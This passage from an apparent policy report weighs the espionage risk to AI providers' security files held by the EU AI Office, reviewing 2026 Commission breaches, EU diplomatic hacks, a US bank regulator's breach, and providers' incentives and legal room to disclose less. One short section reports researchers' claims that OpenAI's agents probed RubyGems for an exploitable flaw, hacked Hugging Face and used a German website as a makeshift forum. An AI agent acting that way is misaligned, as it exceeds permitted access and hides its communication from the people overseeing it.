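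The Court halved the damages because it thought Adams was partly to blame. He had not warned the Commission that the documents could identify him, had not kept in touch and had returned to Switzerland despite the danger. Fabri calls this reasoning flawed, since an informant had no right to follow the investigation and good reason to keep contact to a minimum. Her objection is persuasive for Adams but less so for a large AI company, which has lawyers and can easily mark the sensitive pages. A provider that failed to mark them might have its compensation reduced.

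Actions for damages against the EU normally expire after five years. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Commission argued that Adams had sued too late, but the European Court of Justice held that the time limit could not bar a victim who had learned late what caused the harm. A company could rely on this ruling if it discovered years afterwards that a spy had taken its file from Brussels.

Proving that the Commission was at fault would be harder. In *Holcim (Romania) SA v European Commission*, summarised in New Law Journal (2016), a cement company sought damages over greenhouse gas emission allowances allegedly stolen from it. The company argued that the Commission should pay even if it had done nothing wrong, and lost. An AI provider would probably have to show that the Commission had neglected its duty to secure the file. Much of the evidence would be in the Commission's security records,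 which it would have good reasons to keep confidential.

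## The Commission's record against hackers and spies

Hackers broke into the European Commission's systems at least three times in 2026. The Commission dealt with the first two intrusions within days of noticing them. A month after noticing the third, it would not say whether the attack was over. No public report shows that any of the intruders reached a provider's security file.

### January: the phone-management system

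On 30 January 2026 the Commission found traces of an attack on the central system that manages its staff's mobile phones. Employers use such systems to install apps, enforce passcodes and wipe lost devices. The Commission announced the breach in early February and said the intruders might have seen the names and mobile numbers of some staff. It had contained the attack and cleaned the system within nine hours, and had found no sign that the intruders got into the phones.

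The breach involved Ivanti software, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). The day before the Commission discovered the breach, Ivanti had warned customers about two zero-days in its phone-management product. Ivanti also made the device that an intruder used to enter the US chemical plants' system in 2024.

The nine hours began when the attack was discovered. The Commission has not said when the intruders got in, and attackers were using the flaws before Ivanti disclosed them.

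The known loss was small, though a list of officials' mobile numbers would help anyone planning to put spyware on their phones. The system itself was a more valuable target, because whoever controls it may be able to install software on every phone it manages. The Commission seems to have removed the intruders before they could do that.

### March: the web hosting account

The March theft was much larger, and CERT-EU (2026) published an unusually detailed account of it. The thieves got in through Trivy, a free program that developers use to check software for security flaws. Hackers had tampered with Trivy, and the Commission installed the altered version through its normal software updates. On 19 March the thieves used it to get a secret key to one of the Commission's accounts with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts its public "europa.eu" websites.

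The same day, they ran a program that searches for more keys. They also created a new key and attached it to an existing user to make their activity harder to spot. Then they explored the account and copied data from it.

The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March, five days after the thieves obtained the key. The alerts pointed to misuse of Amazon's programming interfaces, a possible account takeover and an abnormal increase in network traffic. The Commission told CERT-EU the next day, shut off the stolen key and disabled the new ones. It announced the breach on 27 March.

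On 28 March the extortion group ShinyHunters published the stolen data, about 340 gigabytes once unpacked. It related to websites run for up to 71 clients of the hosting service: 42 within the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies.

ShinyHunters claimed to have confidential documents, contracts and the contents of mail servers. When CERT-EU published its account, it had confirmed less, mainly names, usernames and email addresses. It also found 51,992 files connected with outgoing emails, most of them automatic notifications with little content. Some were replies to messages from the public and might have included the original text. CERT-EU was still analysing the databases.

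The thieves left the websites running and did not alter them. Bloomberg's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) quoted Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying the attack had not affected the Commission's internal systems. The stolen key carried management rights that could have let the thieves into other Commission accounts at Amazon, but CERT-EU found no indication that they had used those rights.

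Five days is a respectable time to detect an intruder who got in through a trusted program with a valid key. But one of the alerts was about the volume of traffic, and a spy who took only a Model Report would not have caused a noticeable increase. A 200-page report might take up 10 megabytes, and the data ShinyHunters published was about 34,000 times that size. The alerts about the account itself might still have exposed the spy.

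The Commission began meeting the affected clients on 31 March, a week after the first alerts and three days after the data appeared online. It had also notified their data protection officers, but CERT-EU does not give the date. An AI company in the clients' position would want to be told sooner.

### October: the AI-assisted campaign

The Commission detected another attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later, after an initial investigation, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The Commission has not published how or when the attackers got in. The public learned of the attack on 19 November, when Politico reported it and Regnier confirmed it to journalists.

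Regnier said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, which he declined to name. Politico's source, an EU official, identified it as ARTEX. Martin describes ARTEX as an open-source framework, released in July 2026, that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit flaws in software. The FBI warned in November that some intruders using it had gained privileged access within three hours of choosing a target.

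The attack disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reported that officials could not use Sysper, which handles their pay, leave and timesheets, and had trouble with the system for medical expenses. Outlook email reportedly kept working. The Commission said it had taken several services offline itself as a precaution, so the outages do not prove that the attackers reached those systems.

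On 19 November Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting the staff as a whole. Four days later the Commission confirmed that the attackers had taken personal data from EU Academy, a website offering courses on EU policies to people outside the institutions. According to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026), the data included names and email addresses, and the number of people affected was still unknown. Παναγιωτοπούλου (2026) reported in *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στην Κομισιόν* that users found out from a notice on the website because the Commission did not email them individually.

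The campaign may have continued throughout this period. Xinhua quoted Regnier as saying that the Commission had contained many elements of it, but he would not confirm that it was over. On 23 November the Commission warned its staff in an internal note to expect more outages while it strengthened its systems.

### Who was behind the October campaign

The Commission suspects a hacking group backed by China of a cyberattack on it, according to Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind ongoing EU Commission cyberattack* (2026). Euronews bases this on two people with knowledge of the matter, and the Commission has not formally accused anyone. Officials reportedly call the group "Panda", a name security companies commonly give to groups they link to China.

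The published reasons for suspecting China are fairly weak. The News International's *China-linked hackers suspected in major EU Commission cyberattack* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, gives two: the attack was sophisticated, and the attackers used ARTEX, a tool made by Chinese developers. But anyone can download ARTEX, and the FBI says that both criminals and states use it. Because ARTEX automates skilled work, the attack's sophistication is also weaker evidence of who was responsible. Oren's *China-linked hackers suspected of month-long cyberattack on European Commission* (2026) reports that Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike have linked ARTEX to particular Chinese groups, which strengthens the case against China a little. The investigators may also have better evidence that they have not released.

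The attackers' reported behaviour is more suggestive. They appeared to be testing how far into the Commission's network they could get rather than targeting particular people, and nobody is known to have asked for a ransom. A criminal group would normally have asked for money by then, whereas an intelligence service might explore a network for months so that it could return later.

The News International also calls the October campaign the third China-linked attack on the Commission in 2026. Oren connects the January and March attacks with China too, but notes that neither has been formally attributed to a specific group. For March, this conflicts with the account from CERT-EU, which traces the altered version of Trivy to a group called TeamPCP and says extortionists published the data. Martin reports that officials have not linked the three incidents.

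### Telling the people affected

The Commission publicly confirmed the October attack four weeks after discovering it. The main civil servants' union complained that staff had learned of the breach from the press, according to Euronews' *European Commission staff criticise lack of communication over cyberattack* (2026). When journalists asked on 19 November why the Commission had not disclosed the attack earlier, Regnier said that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. He said that there had been "no hiding whatsoever" and that the Commission had told those affected.

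He has a good reason for keeping quiet in public, but it would not justify keeping a breach from the provider affected. The Commission could tell the company privately that someone had read its file, without describing any countermeasures. It is hard to judge from these cases whether it would do so promptly, because the people affected in both March and October were mostly website users and staff, and the Commission might well treat a large AI company with more urgency.

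### Earlier attacks on the Commission and the EU's diplomats

In March 2011, shortly before a summit of EU leaders, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service suffered what officials called a serious cyberattack. The Commission cut off outside access to email and its internal website, and told staff to change their passwords. The EU set up CERT-EU later that year.

Another attack hit the Commission and several other EU bodies in March 2021. A Commission spokesperson said investigators had not detected a major loss of information but were still at an early stage of their analysis. The Commission did not publicly name the attackers in either case.

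The best-documented espionage cases involve the EU's diplomats. In December 2018 The New York Times reported that hackers had been copying cables from the EU's diplomatic communications network for about three years. The hackers had got in by tricking diplomats in Cyprus into giving up their passwords. The American security company Area 1, which had found the theft, gave the newspaper more than 1,100 of the cables and said the hackers' methods resembled those of a unit of the Chinese military.

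The stolen cables carried low-level markings, and diplomats kept their more secret messages on a separate system. The network connected the foreign ministries of every member state, so one careless ministry could expose the others' reports. A provider's file would be at similar risk if the AI Office shared it with national authorities over a common system.

BuzzFeed News reported a second case in June 2019. Hackers had entered the network of the EU's delegation in Moscow in February 2017, and the EU did not notice until April 2019. The diplomatic service confirmed that it had seen signs of a compromise on the delegation's unclassified network, but it had not announced the breach before the report.

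### Spyware and recruitment

Spies have also gone after individual officials in Brussels. In November 2021 Apple warned some iPhone owners that state-sponsored attackers might be targeting them. Those warned included Didier Reynders, then the justice commissioner, and at least four other people at the Commission, Reuters reported the following April. The warnings concerned a technique that could take over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything.

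Reynders later told a member of the European Parliament that the Commission's experts could not confirm that his phone was infected. They had found signs of compromise on some staff devices but could not be certain who was responsible. Spyware on an official's phone could let a spy read messages, see photographs of documents and listen to meetings, even if the official's department stored every file correctly.

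Other spies seem to have tried to recruit EU staff. In October 2025 the Hungarian outlet Direkt36, working with De Tijd, Der Spiegel and others, reported that Hungarian intelligence officers had posed as diplomats in Brussels and approached Hungarians who worked for the EU institutions. Most of the approaches took place between 2012 and 2018. Olivér Várhelyi, now a commissioner, headed Hungary's mission to the EU for part of that time. He said he had not known of any such attempts, and the Commission promised an internal inquiry.

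The Hungarian officers were reportedly interested in EU business that affected their government, which has little to do with AI. But they worked for a member state and targeted people who already had legitimate access. Encryption and two-step logins would not stop an AI Office employee from reading a Model Report and describing it to someone else. The need-to-know rule for opening files would limit how much any one recruit could reveal.

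### The auditors' findings

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, concluded in *EU bodies must step up their cybersecurity preparedness* (2022) that the institutions' preparedness varied and was overall "not commensurate with the growing threats". Significant incidents rose more than tenfold between 2018 and 2021, according to Agence Europe. The auditors also worried that the institutions' networks are so closely connected that a weakness in one body can expose the rest.

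The auditors found an inconsistent approach to security, with some bodies neglecting established good practice, as Carrier Management (2022) summarised. They also found that few bodies required cybersecurity training for managers responsible for systems containing sensitive information. An untrained manager would be more likely to treat a Model Report as ordinary paperwork.

The audit covered dozens of bodies, from the Commission to small agencies, so its criticisms do not all apply to the Commission, which has far more security staff and money than most of the others. It is also more than four years old. The member states' governments responded to it in *Council conclusions on the Special Report of the European Court of Auditors* (Council of the European Union, 2022), and Regulation 2023/2841 later made many of the practices it found missing compulsory. The Interinstitutional Cybersecurity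 Board reported that every body had met its 2025 deadlines under the regulation, but no comparable outside audit has tested whether the institutions are now harder to break into.

### CERT-EU's figures on state-linked activity

CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026) counted at least 174 hostile groups or individuals active against EU bodies or the countries, sectors and suppliers around them. It attributed 38% of the activity it recorded to espionage and "prepositioning" (gaining access to a system now for use later), and 30% to cybercrime. When CERT-EU could link activity to a country, it was most often China, closely followed by Russia.

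These figures overstate the pressure on the Commission itself. Only a quarter of the recorded activity targeted EU bodies directly. CERT-EU also looks harder for espionage than for most other threats, which probably raises espionage's share. The number of attackers rose from 110 in 2024, but CERT-EU had since expanded its automated monitoring and warns that part of the increase comes from detecting more of them.

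Significant incidents are a better measure because they involve actual harm, or the risk of it, at an EU body. CERT-EU handled nine in 2025, down from 15 the year before. It doesn't know why the number fell and doesn't take it as a sign of weaker threats or better defences.

In seven of the nine incidents, the attackers got in through a software vulnerability, twice using a zero-day. In another, they got in through a service provider with access to an EU body's internal systems. CERT-EU found that flaws in software reachable from the internet were attackers' most damaging way in. This suggests that the Commission could avoid much of the danger by keeping providers' files on a system that cannot be reached from the internet. It would still have to guard against insiders and infected drives.

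### Criminals and intelligence services

For an AI company, a theft by criminals would be very different from a theft by spies. Criminals who steal data usually want money, so they threaten to publish it or offer it for sale. In March the stolen files were online nine days after the thieves obtained their key. Publishing a provider's file could do severe damage, because every other attacker could read it. But the company would know what it had lost and could start repairing its defences.

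A spy who steals a company's security details has good reason to keep the theft secret, because the details stay useful for longer if the company changes nothing. The table compares the main cases, including the theft of companies' vaccine documents from the European Medicines Agency.

| Case | What the intruders reached | Reported or suspected intruder | Time from entry to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
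| Diplomatic cables, reported in 2018 | Diplomatic reports with low-level markings | China | About three years |
| Moscow delegation, reported in 2019 | An unclassified network | Russia | About two years |
| Medicines Agency, 2020 | Companies' confidential documents | Russia and China | More than a month |
| Phone management, January 2026 | Possibly staff names and mobile numbers | China, in some press reports | Not published |
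| Web hosting, March 2026 | Data behind public websites | Criminals; China in some press reports | Five days |
| October 2026 campaign | Names and email addresses from a training website, possibly more | China | Not published |

The two longest intrusions were both espionage. Six cases are too few to prove a pattern, and the EU's detection has probably improved since 2019. The table also includes only detected intrusions, so a spy who quietly copied a few documents from a Commission system and left would not appear in it.

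### Which systems the intruders reached

None of the intrusions disclosed at the Commission in 2026 is known to have reached a case file, the set of documents that officials collect when they supervise or investigate a company. The stolen data came mainly from public websites, which organisations usually separate from their internal work because the sites are constantly exposed to attack. The March theft therefore does not show that the same thieves could have opened a Model Report.

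The October campaign is more troubling. In March the Commission could say that its internal systems were unaffected, but in October it had to take some of them offline. The AI Office would not keep a Model Report in personnel systems, but a spy looking to recruit an employee could use them to learn who works there and whose contract is about to end. No public report shows that the attackers obtained this information.

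There is no public evidence of an intrusion into the Commission's systems for information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. This is mildly reassuring, because these systems have stronger protection and fewer users. But the Commission would be least likely to announce a breach of these systems, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that they are secure. The 2018 case is somewhat better evidence that classification protects information, because the hackers spent years in the network for low-level cables and are not reported to have reached the separate system for secret cables.

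A provider's file would normally be unclassified, so the Commission's ordinary internal systems are the relevant comparison. It is doubtful that those systems are safe against a state. If the suspicion about China is right, a state-backed group was still active in some of them a month after the Commission noticed it.

### Whether the record is worse than it should be

In the Commission's defence, any institution of its size will have incidents. The EU institutions employ about 40,000 people in Brussels alone, according to ABC News, and are an obvious target for every government that wants to know what the EU will do next. A year with no reported intrusions would suggest either great luck or a failure to look for them.

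The Commission also deserves credit for parts of its response. It discovered the January attack the day after Ivanti disclosed the flaws. In March it shut out the thieves within about a day of the first alerts, even though they had got in through a security tool that many other organisations trusted. It then let CERT-EU publish a detailed account, which few companies would do after a theft of that size.

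These points show that the Commission is probably no worse at security than most large public bodies. That may not be enough to protect a full description of a provider's defences. The leading AI companies spend heavily to keep out the same attackers, while the Commission's network has to serve tens of thousands of people, so the description could be easier to steal from the Commission than from the provider.

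Several groups have broken into ordinary Commission systems, so a capable state that kept trying probably could too. The public cases provide almost no evidence about whether it could then find and copy a particular provider's security file, which depends on how the AI Office stores its files. These attacks might all have failed against a well-separated system with few users.

### No known theft from the AI Office

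No public report shows that anyone has stolen a provider's security file from the AI Office, or that any of the 2026 intruders looked for one. Oren, summarising the Euronews report, writes that the October attackers were not necessarily after particular databases. There is no evidence that the timing of the October attack was linked to the Office's first formal requests to providers, sent two months earlier, though some of the answers had presumably arrived by then.

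The absence of reports is good evidence against a theft by criminals. An extortion group that had obtained a leading AI company's security details would probably have threatened to publish them by now, and the threat would have been hard to keep out of the news.

It is much weaker evidence against espionage. Suppose a spy had copied a Model Report in October 2025, soon after providers began sending them. If the Commission took as long to notice as the EU did in Moscow, it would find out in December 2027. Even then it might tell only the provider, and neither would have much reason to announce the theft.

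The files may also have attracted little attention so far. The Office has been collecting them for only about 16 months, and foreign intelligence services may not yet know how much detail they contain.

When its investigation of the October campaign ends, the Commission could resolve some of this uncertainty by telling each provider whether the attackers reached any system that had held the provider's file, including the platform the provider used to send it. If the Commission's logs do not go back far enough to show this, it should tell the provider so, because the provider would then be wise to assume that the file had been read.

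## Why providers may disclose less, and how far the law lets them

A provider that fears a spy will read its security documentation can limit the damage by including less detail, but leaving out too much could lead to a fine. How much the provider writes should depend partly on how likely it thinks each outcome is.

### A model of the incentive

All the figures in this model are invented. Suppose a provider is choosing between a full description of its defences and a thin one. It makes four estimates for the coming year:

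- a 10% chance that someone steals the full description from the Commission
- a 50% chance that the thief then attacks the company
- a rise of 2 percentage points in the attack's chance of success, say from 5% to 7%, because the thief has the description
- a loss of €20 billion if the attack succeeds and the thief gets the model weights

The expected cost of the full description is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.02 × €20 billion, or €20 million.

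A thin description would give a thief nothing useful but could bring a fine of €500 million. The full description has an expected cost of €20 million, so the thin one is cheaper only if the company puts the chance of that fine below 4%. At 2%, the thin description's expected cost is €10 million, and at 5% it is €25 million.

The Commission could get fuller descriptions by punishing thin ones more often or by protecting its files better. If it cut the chance of theft from 10% to 4%, the company's expected loss from giving a full description would fall to €8 million. The company would then choose the full description even if a thin one carried only a 2% chance of a fine.

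The calculation assumes that the thief would have attacked anyway and that the description only improved the thief's chance of success. If the thief attacks only because the description revealed a promising gap, the company should count the whole 7% chance of success. The expected cost then rises to €70 million, and the chance of a fine would have to exceed 14% for the expected fine to outweigh it.

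A real company could also take a middle course, explaining how each control works but leaving out names, alarm settings and unfixed faults. If that raised a thief's chance of success by 0.25 percentage points and carried a 0.5% chance of the fine, each risk would have an expected cost of €2.5 million. The total, €5 million, is lower than for either extreme. The model therefore predicts that companies are more likely to submit competent reports without the most sensitive details than to stay silent.

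Fines are a weaker threat to smaller companies. They are capped at 3% of turnover, so only a company with a turnover of about €17 billion or more could be fined €500 million. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined at most €30 million, and even a 5% chance of that fine would have an expected cost of only €1.5 million. If its model were nearly as attractive to thieves as a larger company's, the fine would hardly affect its decision about how much to disclose.

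### What the model leaves out

The model includes only the provider's own losses. A thief could also use the stolen weights to harm the public, for example in cyberattacks. If that harm came to €100 billion, the full description would impose an expected cost of €100 million on people who have no say in what the company writes.

It also leaves out the public value of verification. An official who reads a full description might spot a weakness that the company had missed or put off fixing. In the model, sending the description raises the yearly chance of losing the weights by a tenth of a percentage point (0.10 × 0.50 × 0.02). If the Office's questions led to repairs that lowered the chance by more than that, both the company and the public would be safer with the full description. The size of the public harm doesn't change this, because a theft does the same harm whether or not the thief used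 the description.

The company may still prefer to disclose little because it doubts, perhaps rightly, that a small team in Brussels would find anything its own engineers had missed. But a company has less reason to spend money on its defences if it knows nobody can check its account of them, and much of the harm from weak defences would fall on other people.

### The breach at the US bank regulator

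The closest precedent for companies withholding information comes from American banking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) regulates more than 1,000 US banks, which hold over $16 trillion in assets, according to S&P Global. On 8 April 2025, it notified Congress of a major breach of its email system. Six days later, the OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that the intruder had gained access to staff emails and attachments through a service account with administrator privileges. Service accounts are normally used by software rather than people.

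Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* reports that the intruder got into more than 100 accounts and is believed to have read over 150,000 emails. The break-in began in May 2023 according to S&P Global, or June 2023 according to Finextra, and lasted until February 2025, when Microsoft alerted the OCC to suspicious activity. PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks* reports that the emails may have contained details of banks' cybersecurity protections and assessments of their vulnerabilities. An AI provider's security file might hold very similar information.

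JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon responded by pausing electronic sharing with the OCC, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025), a Bloomberg report. Its sources said the banks were worried about the security of their own networks. S&P Global lists Bank of America among the banks that paused some sharing, but Bursztynsky, in *Major U.S. banks pause data sharing with this federal bureau*, describes the bank as moving to electronic channels it considered more secure.

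This is fairly good evidence that large, closely supervised companies will restrict what they send to a regulator they think is insecure, but it comes from unnamed sources, and JPMorgan and BNY declined to comment. The reports describe a pause in electronic sharing, not a refusal to answer, and a bank can still show an examiner documents at its own offices. A former OCC enforcement official, cited in GRC Report's *OCC Email Breach Prompts JPMorgan & BNY Mellon to Curb Data Sharing*, called the banks' response a fundamental challenge to the agency's authority to examine them. That may be too strong if the banks objected mainly to sending information electronically.

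AI providers would find it harder than the banks did to send documents another way, because the European Commission requires them to use EU SEND. A provider that distrusts the Commission's systems therefore has a stronger reason to put less in its documents. No provider has publicly announced doing this since the intrusions at the Commission in 2026, but a provider that had cut details would have little reason to announce it.

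### Writing in general terms

Providers can most easily disclose less by using general wording, which is often lawful because the Code of Practice does not specify how detailed a security description must be. Measure 7.3 of the Code requires signatories to describe the "limitations" of safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the equivalent list for security mitigations has no such item. A signatory could therefore leave known weaknesses out of its security description without breaching the letter of that measure.

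A signatory could not leave security faults out of its reasoning. The Report must show how the security measures meet the Security Goal, and a fault serious enough to defeat the Goal would make that account false. The signatory must also justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it has allowed. That margin must account for the chance that someone gets around the security measures, but the Code does not require the signatory to name the server on which this might happen.

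Vagueness becomes riskier once the Office asks a formal question. The Commission can fine a company just for giving an incomplete answer, but it would have to show a breach of the AI Act to fine a company over a vague Model Report. Whether an answer is incomplete depends heavily on the wording of the request. If the Office asks how many people can approve a decryption, "a small number" is plainly incomplete. If it asks a broad question about access, "We restrict access to authorised staff" might pass.

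### Redactions and confidentiality clauses

An American provider might try to redact details under the Code's national security exception, but that exception covers only passages that a law obliges the company to withhold. An informal government request would not be enough, nor would the company's own view that the details are dangerous. Most facts about a company's defences, such as where it keeps its weights, are ordinary business information that no government has classified.

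The exception could matter more if providers do more classified work for the US government on the systems that hold their best models. The Commission would find it hard to challenge a redaction made under the exception because it could not see the redacted text, but it could ask the company which law applied. The exception is also part of the voluntary Code, so it does not by itself excuse a company from answering a formal request under the Act.

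Confidentiality clauses also give companies a way to disclose less. Signatories have to share outside security reviews only as far as their existing confidentiality obligations allow, and they help write those obligations. Some clauses protect the reviewer, who may not want competitors to see its methods. Others protect only the company, which could waive them at any time, so a company that relied on one of these would be choosing to withhold the review.

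The Code covers "existing" obligations, so a signatory would find it awkward to add a new clause just before a review to keep the results from the Office. A company could instead ask the reviewer for a spoken briefing, since the Code requires only "available reports". This would be bad practice, because engineers need a written record to fix the faults. If the Commission formally asked for the findings, a private contract would probably be a weak defence.

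### Late and partial answers

A company can also keep details from the European Commission for a while by asking for more time to answer. The Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 allows such a request if the company gives reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether those reasons are sound and whether a delay would harm its investigation. If the company will fix a server in three weeks and would rather describe it afterwards, that seems a good reason, and an extension would leave less in the file for a spy.

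The regulation makes some cruder tactics ineffective. In an evaluation or a fine case, the Commission can treat an unusable document as if it had never arrived, so a company can't meet a deadline by sending an encrypted file and keeping the key. When a company responds to preliminary findings, its information must be "correct, complete and not misleading". If the Commission closes a case based on information that turns out to be incomplete, it can reopen the case.

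Companies can also decide that they have nothing to report. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about RubyGems, an online software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, partly by looking for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

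OpenAI reported its agents' hack of Hugging Face, but not an incident in which they used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv suggests the company may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. The Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it, so a narrow reading may be lawful. Fear of spies does not seem to explain the omission, because OpenAI had still filed no report a week after the researchers published their account of the incident.

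The Commission has since put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December it was still assessing their replies to its October requests, and cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act, which exempts research, covers incidents during testing. Even so, a formal investigation would probably make providers think a fine is more likely, which in the invented model is enough to change what they write.

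### Staying outside the Code

A provider that has not signed the Code does not have to give the Office a Model Report. It has not promised to describe "all security mitigations" and can choose its own format, so it might well disclose less at first.

The provider still has to prove compliance by other means. It must report to the AI Office on the measures it has taken, according to Orrick's law firm summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It may also face more requests for access to evaluate its models, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. For a company worried about espionage, this could be a bad trade, because evaluators may get working accounts on its systems.

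### What the industry asked for

Companies could raise these worries when the Commission consulted on its draft implementing regulation from 12 March to 9 April 2026 (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, sent a five-page response. The table compares some of CCIA Europe's requests with the final text.

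| What CCIA Europe wanted | What the Commission adopted |
|---|---|
| A strong cybersecurity duty on the Commission and its experts, based on EU data protection law | No such provision, though Article 78 of the AI Act still requires "adequate and effective" measures |
| Compulsory security protocols for outside experts, verified by the Commission | The Commission must assess whether experts have protocols, and experts must maintain them |
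| Access to the case file only for people who need to know | Outside advisers to the accused company normally see everything unredacted |
| No power to switch off a provider's logs | The power remains, within the limits of what the evaluation needs |
| A say in how providers send real-time data | The Commission may invite the provider to suggest a method |
| At least four weeks to answer preliminary findings | At least 21 days, up from 14 in the draft |
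| Exceptions to the 50-page limit on written answers | The limit remains, but annexes of evidence do not count towards it |

Several of these requests make sense on security grounds. CCIA Europe pointed out that a provider told to switch off its logs might struggle to meet its duty under Article 55 to keep the model secure. It also objected that one expert could evaluate competing providers, which might leak trade secrets or lead the providers to adopt the same weaknesses. The final regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's recent contracts with providers when judging independence, but it does not prevent the same expert from evaluating several providers.

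The response is weaker evidence about espionage. It does not mention spies or foreign states, or warn that companies will disclose less. It objects to broad access to models, citing the exposure of "extremely sensitive proprietary information and trade secrets". It also asks for tighter limits on reopening closed cases, which would help companies defend themselves but would not make a file harder to steal.

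Companies' published safety policies cannot settle the matter either. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched public company documents to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. But a company may sensibly leave a detail out of a public document and still give it to the Office. The comparison would be more useful to the Office, which has good reason to ask for more if a provider's confidential Model Report contains no more about security than its website does.

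### The cryptographic weaknesses

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first, had done so promptly, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

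The statement names no other government. It is not publicly known whether either company told an EU body before the US government's announcement on 2 December. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that American, British and Australian agencies joined eight technology companies in calling for faster adoption of post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that does not share these weaknesses.

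The Commission responded on 3 December that it shared the American concerns, HuffPost Greece reported. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) says that German cybersecurity authorities might bring forward their own deadlines for the change. Italy's cybersecurity agency also issued an alert, according to Euronews. These reactions show that European authorities took the news seriously, but they could have reacted the same way to the public announcement.

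Even if the companies told no one in Brussels, they may not have broken any EU rule. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, and a Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. The weaknesses are also in cryptography that everyone uses, not in one company's defences. Still, the case shows that both companies will limit who knows about a dangerous weakness and chose to work closely with their home government.

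The discovery also gives providers a new reason to worry about sending files to the Commission. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. According to HuffPost Greece, the EU's target for critical infrastructure is still 2030, and it is unclear whether the Commission has scheduled an upgrade of its own encryption. If the affected algorithms protect files on their way to Brussels, a spy could record the traffic now and read it later. The two companies have not named the algorithms, so few people can judge how likely this is. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

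### Other reasons for a thin report

A provider that had never thought about spies could still have several reasons to tell the Office little:

- **Trade secrets.** The way a company arranges its chips and networks may help it train models more cheaply than its rivals. It may not trust the Commission to keep this from a competitor's advisers.
- **Liability.** A written list of known faults could help the Commission prove that the company's security was inadequate. If the list became public, customers could use it in court after a breach.
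- **Cost.** Someone has to write the description, and the people who know the details are usually the engineers who should be fixing the faults.
- **Ignorance.** A company cannot list every device that holds its weights if it has never made the register.

Fear of liability is probably the most serious alternative to fear of espionage as an explanation for why providers disclose less, because both make a company reluctant to write down an unfixed weakness. The company may want to delete a paragraph about one because its security chief worries that a spy will read it, or because its lawyer worries that the Commission will.

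### Whether security is a pretext

A sceptic could argue that the danger of espionage is mostly an excuse for disclosing less. Companies generally want less supervision, and citing foreign spies sounds better than admitting that a disclosure would take their engineers a month or get them fined. The excuse is also hard to disprove, because the Commission cannot publish the details of its defences to show that a file would be safe.

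The suspicion is reasonable, especially when an industry group puts its security requests in the same document as requests for more pages and more time. But a company's reason for withholding details can be convenient and still be correct, and hackers did get into several Commission systems in 2026. The Office should judge whether a particular detail would help a thief and whether the Office needs it, and it can do both without deciding whether the company is sincere.

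Companies' motives for disclosing less matter more when the Office is choosing a remedy. A safer channel for submitting details would help if they fear theft, but not if they fear fines. The table lists the behaviour each motive should produce.

| Main motive | What the company would hold back | What should make it share more |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of espionage | Names, alarm settings and unfixed weaknesses | A more secure way to share them |
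| Trade secrets | Designs and techniques that save money | A firm promise that no rival's advisers will see them |
| Liability | Faults and failed tests, old or new | A promise not to use them as evidence for a fine |
| Cost | Anything it would have to write specially | A longer deadline, or permission to send existing documents |
| Ignorance | Whatever it has not checked | Time to find out |

Bank of America reportedly responded to the OCC breach by looking for a safer channel instead of just sending less, which fits a fear of theft. A company that raises a new objection to every proposed channel seems more likely to be avoiding the questions. A provider also cannot easily claim that the Commission is too insecure to receive its network diagrams if it freely gives them to a consultancy with ordinary office security.

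In proceedings over fines, the European Commission's regulation also allows it to require companies to give reasons for each confidentiality claim and a short description of every redacted passage. A description such as "the login times of the night team" would point to a worry about intruders, while "the price we pay for chips" would point to a worry about competitors.

A provider's willingness to describe flaws it has already fixed is a better test of why it withholds information. A fixed flaw is of little use to a spy, but it could still show that the provider's security was once inadequate. A provider that mainly fears espionage should therefore be willing to describe it, while one that mainly fears a fine would still have reason not to. The Office could ask every provider which serious weaknesses it fixed more than a year ago, with little risk if the answers were stolen.

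## Checking security without collecting the details

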